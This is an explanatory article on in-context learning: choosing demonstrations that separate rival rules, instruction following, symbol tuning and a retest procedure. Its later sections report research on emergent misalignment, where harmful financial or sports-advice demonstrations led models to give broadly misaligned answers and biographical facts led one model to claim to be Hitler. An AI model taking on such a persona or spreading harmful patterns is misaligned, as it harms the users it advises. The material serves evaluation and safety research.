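A user who can list the rival rules can work out which example to add. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) studies a related problem, which clarifying question a model should ask. It shows that, when nothing is known about which solutions are more likely, the best question divides the remaining candidates into equal groups. The method has a model generate several candidate solutions and several questions, then picks the question whose answer would rule out the most candidates on average.

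Asking a user to label a review works in the same way. Of the four rules that fit the film and restaurant prompt, two assign one label to a positive restaurant review and two assign the other. If the rules are equally likely, the user's label for one such review provides one bit of information. A label for a negative film review then separates the remaining two rules, so two labels are enough to identify the rule. Labelling a second positive restaurant review would add nothing if the labels are reliable.

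With the unequal prior used earlier, the first label provides 0.88 bits, because the user gives a 1 with probability 0.7. The two labels still identify the rule. A longer list of rival rules requires more labels, and the method can't distinguish the intended rule from one that nobody thought of.

The most informative demonstrations often come in pairs that differ only in the intended feature:

```
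Input: The waiter brought us the wrong soup!    Label: 1
Input: The waiter brought us the wrong soup.    Label: 0
```

This pair rules out sentiment, topic and vocabulary at once, because these are the same in both reviews.

A system with a large pool of labelled examples can look for such contrasts automatically. A common method picks the examples most similar to the query, but these often share one label, so they don't show what would change it. *EdgeLM* (Omidvartehrani, Daviran and colleagues, 2026) instead selects two sets of nearby examples. One covers different labels within the query's neighbourhood. The other contains similar examples that the model got wrong without demonstrations, and the prompt shows its wrong answer before the right one.

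Tests of the method covered five kinds of table-cleaning task, such as finding duplicate records, with fifteen datasets, five models and five demonstrations per prompt. In nearly every combination of task and model, the method gave the best result or one within a standard deviation of the best. These tasks had one intended answer, so the results show that contrasting examples help a model apply a rule more accurately, but don't directly show that such examples can overcome a preference for another feature.

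### Do instructions now settle the choice?

Models follow instructions much better than they did in 2023. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on instructions that contradict a familiar task: report the opposite sentiment, choose a wrong option, or return twice the correct number. The prompts had no demonstrations, and the models answered without reasoning first. The table shows the percentage of items on which each model still gave the usual answer, counting only items it had answered correctly under a normal instruction.

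| Parameters | Film reviews | Financial news | Science questions | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 93.6 | 97.7 | 79.8 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 84.1 | 94.1 | 92.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 36.8 | 32.5 | 36.1 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 49.9 | 57.3 | 20.1 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 8.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 17.7 |

On sentiment, the smallest model almost always ignored the instruction, and the largest usually followed it. On MultiArith, however, the largest model did worse than the one with 9 billion parameters. The wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal in the middle of the size range. On financial news, the 9-billion model's failure rate averaged 57% across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so one wording must have worked on almost every item and another must have failed on more than 80%.

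Other recent results suggest that demonstrations often add little once a model can follow the instruction. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and text, found that four or eight demonstrations helped instruction-tuned models only marginally but helped base models much more. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models did about as well on two sets of mathematics problems with an instruction alone as with worked examples, even high-quality ones. The models in both studies could already do the tasks, so there was little for them to learn from the examples.

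Examples don't always help, even on simple requests. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 models on short, self-contained directives and found that they did not reliably produce acceptable outputs. Adding three examples increased the share of acceptable outputs for only 12 of the models, with no steady trend by size. In the Qwen family, examples helped the versions with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters but not those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion.

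Unlike the experiments by Si and colleagues, none of these set two features against each other. The Qwen3.5 results are the most relevant, because overriding a familiar task by instruction is probably harder than choosing between two rules that both fit the demonstrations. They suggest that a clear instruction will make a large current model use the intended feature in most cases, if the model can detect it. An instruction alone is not enough for a small model, or for a feature that the model detects poorly.

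### Training the model to use its demonstrations

Symbol tuning is a form of fine-tuning that makes a model rely more on its demonstrations. The training prompts contain no instructions, and arbitrary symbols replace the usual label words:

```
Input: A gripping film with a superb lead.        Answer: foo
Input: The soup was cold and the waiter rude.     Answer: bar
```

The symbols change from prompt to prompt, so the model can learn what they mean only from the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* trained instruction-tuned PaLM models on 22 classification datasets, with about 30,000 symbols and 2 to 10 demonstrations per class, then tested them on eleven other tasks with new symbols. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, depending on which hints the test prompt contained.

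| Parameters | Label words and instruction | Label words only | Instruction only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | −6.3 | −7.3 | +15.8 | +8.6 |
| 62 billion | +1.2 | +0.8 | +14.4 | +9.8 |
| 540 billion | +2.2 | +1.4 | +9.3 | +5.5 |

The gains from symbol tuning were largest when the prompt had no meaningful label words. The smallest model got worse on prompts with meaningful label words, perhaps because the training weakened its prior knowledge. Accuracy at following flipped labels rose by 26 to 34 points but on average was still not significantly better than chance. Most of the benefit came within the first 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Mixing a small share of symbol-tuning data, such as 16%, into ordinary instruction data was enough for most of the gains in the table, but accuracy at following flipped labels improved with a larger share.

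Symbol tuning should make a model more responsive to disambiguating examples, but it doesn't train the model to prefer topic to sentiment when both fit. Tamkin and colleagues trained for ambiguity more directly by fine-tuning the base GPT-3 on 272 prompts from four AmbiBench tasks. In these prompts, two features varied and the examples gradually showed which one mattered. On the two remaining tasks, whose features were new to the model, the fine-tuned model matched the best instruction-tuned GPT-3 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so the gain depended on the ambiguity in the training prompts.

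The held-out tasks used the same kind of short template sentences, so it is unclear how far the skill extends beyond them. Elsewhere, further training has often had narrow effects, as when the definition exercises taught models to combine word endings. On numerical functions, the effect of further training on a model's bias depended on the training method.

### A procedure, with a retest

1. Write the intended rule in one sentence and list the rivals that also fit the demonstrations. If a short program can compute the feature, as with length, capitals or final punctuation, use the program instead of a language model.
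2. Collect examples on which each rival disagrees with the intended rule, in equal numbers of each kind, and some on which all the rules agree. Set half of them aside for the final test.
3. Run the current prompt on the other half. If the model already follows the intended rule, go straight to the final test.
4. Use label words that name the classes of the intended feature and would make no sense for a rival. Avoid "yes" and "no", and check that the model doesn't give one label to everything.
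5. Add an instruction that names the feature and states what each label means. Try several wordings, especially with a small model. With a base model, go to the next step instead.
6. Add examples that contradict each rival, preferably in pairs that differ only in the intended feature. If the model still makes errors, put a short explanation before each label.
7. Consider fine-tuning only if these changes fail and the task will stay the same for a long time. The training data must also contain examples that contradict the rivals, since otherwise fine-tuning leaves the same choice open.

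The final test should use the examples set aside in step 2. The user chose the prompt for its score on the other examples, so that score overstates its accuracy. When the prompt is fixed, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of test examples. For example, 190 correct answers on 200 independent disambiguating examples give 95% accuracy, with a 95% interval of about 92% to 98%. An experiment on a model's general bias must also account for variation in the demonstrations. The user should check accuracy separately for each kind of example, because an average can hide a rival feature that still controls the answers. The test should be repeated whenever the prompt or the model version changes.

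## Checking whether the pattern spreads beyond the task

Demonstrations can show how to handle each input without showing how far the pattern extends. Suppose every demonstration answers a question about money with reckless advice. These answers fit both the rule "give bad advice about money" and the rule "be a careless assistant". More questions about money can't separate the two rules, just as more reviews of the same two kinds can't separate sentiment from topic. The disambiguating example here is a question unrelated to money.

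Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow bad examples make a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects. The term comes from work on fine-tuning by Betley and colleagues (2025). Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* that examples in a prompt can also cause it, without changing the weights. Their result left open whether reading harmful answers is enough or the model has to treat them as examples of how to reply.

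### The same answers as demonstrations or as documents

To separate these possibilities, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the harmful answers fixed and changed how the prompt presented them. The researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers from a collection of risky financial advice, and ten more sets from a collection of dangerous advice on extreme sports. Each set appeared in two prompts, once as an assistant's replies to users and once, word for word, as excerpts from documents to consult.

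After each prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64 questions from an established test of broad misalignment, which gave 640 answers per condition. Claude Opus 4.8 rated each answer for alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Because some questions touched on money or physical risk, the researchers also reported results for a stricter set of 35 questions that excluded those subjects, health, illegal acts and vulnerable people. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

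| Questions | Finance, demonstrations | Finance, documents | Sports, demonstrations | Sports, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 30.6 | 0.6 | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Strict 35 | 28.6 | 1.1 | 31.4 | 1.4 |

Over all 64 questions, the gap was 30.0 percentage points for finance (95% interval about 20 to 41) and 31.6 for sports (about 22 to 42). The intervals allow for variation between questions and between sets of examples. All ten sets gave a gap in the same direction in both domains. If the presentation made no difference, the chance of this in any one domain would be 2 in 1,024. But the size of the gap varied widely between sets, from 11 to 41 points in finance, so a single set could have been very misleading.

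The effect also varied by question. Within the strict set, demonstrations produced more misaligned answers than documents on 21 questions for finance and 22 for sports, but not on the rest. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, whereas after documents it suggested learning a few phrases and getting to know people gradually.

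Two people also rated 320 of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. They judged 31.3% of the answers misaligned after financial demonstrations and none after financial documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%. The automatic judge flagged 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and rarely flagged any others, so automatic scoring does not explain the gap.

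Other models were much less affected. After financial demonstrations, 10.9% of Grok 4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with none after documents. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 1.6% and 0.8%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a smaller test with 32 answers per condition. A model that gives misaligned answers 5% of the time would still give none in 32 about one time in five, so these zeros rule out an effect as large as Gemini's but not a small one. Open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

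The subject of the examples also mattered. With one set of demonstrations for each subject, bad medical advice produced misaligned answers 4.7% of the time on Gemini, compared with 40% for financial advice.

### Why reading the answers was not enough

The document prompts also left out the users' questions, and that omission could have explained the gap. Liu and colleagues therefore put the questions back but labelled each question-answer pair as either an example of what not to do or a report of someone else's case. The rates of misaligned answers were 0% and 0.8%, respectively, compared with 37.5% for ordinary demonstrations with the same financial advice.

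Another control compared harmful documents with safe ones of about the same length. When the prompt presented the documents as behaviour to continue, the harmful ones led to misaligned answers 54% of the time in both domains, and the safe ones never did. The spread therefore depended on both harmful content and a prompt that treated it as a pattern to follow.

Results from fine-tuning are partly similar. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on documents written by people did not cause coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from selected documents did. Pairs generated from random documents had a much weaker effect, so the content contributed more than the format.

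### An inferred character or a conflict with safety training?

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of character is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes language models as able to simulate many characters, or personas, and training as refining one of them, the helpful assistant. In this account, training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Demonstrations could work similarly. Someone who gives reckless advice about money is probably reckless about other things too, so the broad rule may have a higher prior than the narrow one.

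Afonin and colleagues instead explain the effect as a conflict between following the context and safety training. As evidence, they found that telling the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

The best support for the persona explanation comes from demonstrations that contain nothing harmful. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *in context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B ordinary biographical facts about Adolf Hitler as question-and-answer pairs. After about ten facts, the model began to identify itself as Hitler, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. The share of answers in which it claimed to be Hitler followed the S-curve of Bigelow and colleagues' formula and reached 50% at about six facts. Facts such as a birthplace don't obviously conflict with safety training, so a conflict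 can't easily explain why the answers to the unrelated questions changed.

Examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names caused essentially no change of persona, even with 90 of them. This suggests that examples change the persona only if they point to a character the model learned about in training. But reckless financial advice, unlike biographical facts, doesn't identify a particular person, so their effects may have different causes.

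Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used biographical facts about historical figures in the same way to give a model a persona. They trained classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. With the facts in the prompt, the model answered in character, but its internal representation of what is true changed little. That representation changed much more in models with emergent misalignment from fine-tuning. Similar answers after prompting and after fine-tuning may therefore come from different internal changes.

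Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a general evil persona does not explain the effect of fine-tuning either. Their fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that resembled the training data. The correlation between harmfulness and distance from those data averaged −0.75 over four models. When the prompt contained eight harmful demonstrations in place of fine-tuning, the correlation averaged +0.43. This comparison is weak evidence about narrow demonstrations, because the eight examples answered broad questions about subjects such as ruling the world. The researchers also seem to have measured distance from the fine-tuning data in both cases. Measuring distance from narrow demonstrations would show whether their influence fades as questions become less similar to them.

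Some of Liu and colleagues' results fit the conflict explanation better. With financial demonstrations, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers fell from about 40% after two to eight examples to 8% after 64, as refusals became more common. If each example added evidence for a careless character, the rate should have risen. However, this experiment used a single set of examples, so the particular answers in the longer prompts may have caused the decline.

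The researchers also placed harmful answers in the assistant's own earlier turns, where they should be good evidence of its character. At most 4.8% of the answers from Gemini and Grok were then misaligned, unless the prompt also presented the earlier answers as a pattern to continue.

Neither explanation is sufficient alone. If all the examples concern money, a model can follow the context without giving reckless advice about friendship, so the conflict explanation doesn't account for why the model chooses the broad rule. The persona explanation does, but it requires some models to have a very strong prior for their usual character. Both could be right if the model infers a broad pattern and its safety training then determines whether that pattern appears in the answer.

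Harmless patterns could help separate these two steps. An experimenter could write demonstrations that give sound financial advice in a gloomy tone, then ask the model about cooking. If the gloomy tone carries over to cooking but the recklessness of reckless financial demonstrations never does, the model probably generalises broadly while its safety training blocks the harmful pattern. If neither carries over, the model may be applying both patterns only to financial advice.

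Another experiment would test for traits that the demonstrations never show. For example, a model playing a careless character should also make careless mistakes in arithmetic, whereas a model that only continues the pattern in its context should make no more arithmetic mistakes than usual.

### Adding out-of-task questions to a test

Any test of demonstrations can include questions from outside the task, but a strange answer to one of them doesn't always mean that the model's general behaviour has changed. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, which describes a student project on fine-tuned models, distinguishes three levels of spread. The table applies them to demonstrations of bad financial advice, using invented model answers.

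| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Within the task | Where should I put my savings? | Put everything into one share. |
| The task's subject in an open question | What is your wish? | To bet everything on one share. |
| General change | How can I make friends in a new city? | Reckless advice about friendship |

Only the last row is evidence of a general change. In the student project, the automatic judge also counted answers at the second level, such as replies written as fiction or as database queries. Describing the training data to the judge removed most of these from the count. For in-context learning, the judge could be given a description of the demonstrations instead. One commenter on the project points out that this matters most when comparing models, because one model may return to the subject of its examples more often than another.

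Out-of-task questions are also useful when the task is harmless. After sixteen labelled reviews, a model might answer an unrelated question with a bare "1", or answer it worse than usual. *LLM Task Interference* (2024) found that earlier turns on one task could lower a model's performance on the next, and that the distance between the tasks only weakly predicted the loss. The test should therefore include some ordinary questions with known answers, so that a judge is less likely to mistake a loss of ability for a change of character.

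The experimenter should choose the questions before seeing any results, because the choice has a large effect on the result. In Berczi and colleagues' experiment, the alignment score fell by about 39 points on the five main questions but by only 17 on a broader set of 38. Each question should follow the demonstrations in a separate conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next.

Three comparison prompts help identify the cause of any change: one with no demonstrations, one with sensible answers to the same questions, and one that presents the original answers as documents. As in the test of feature bias, the experimenter should repeat all of this with several sets of demonstrations, and people who don't know the condition should check a sample of the judge's ratings.

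A simple way to summarise the results comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned models under one system prompt and subtracted the average rate of the learned behaviour under other system prompts from its rate under that one. The equivalent for demonstrations is

narrowness = rate within the task − average rate on out-of-task questions

A narrowness of 10 points could come from rates of 70% and 60%, which is a broad change, or from 10% and 0%, which is hardly any change, so the experimenter should report both rates along with the difference.

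Work on fine-tuning gives another reason to do so. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on examples of unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, the results from different models and training settings fell close to a single line:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside the task) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate within the task)

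The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose that α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 (invented figures). A model with a rate of 50% within the task then has 31% outside it, and one with 84% within the task has 54% outside it. Narrowness rises from 19 to 30 points, although both models lie on the same line and the second has only learned the behaviour more strongly. It is unclear whether demonstrations produce such a line, but an experimenter could check by plotting the two rates for different numbers of examples.

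If a pattern spreads too far, further demonstrations can show the model where not to apply it. Berczi and colleagues mixed biographical facts inside special markers with ordinary assistant answers outside them. Llama then adopted the persona described by the facts on questions with the markers and stayed closer to its usual character on the others. Similarly, a prompt that demonstrates an unusual style for one task could include a normal answer to an unrelated question. The out-of-task questions would then show whether that one example was enough.
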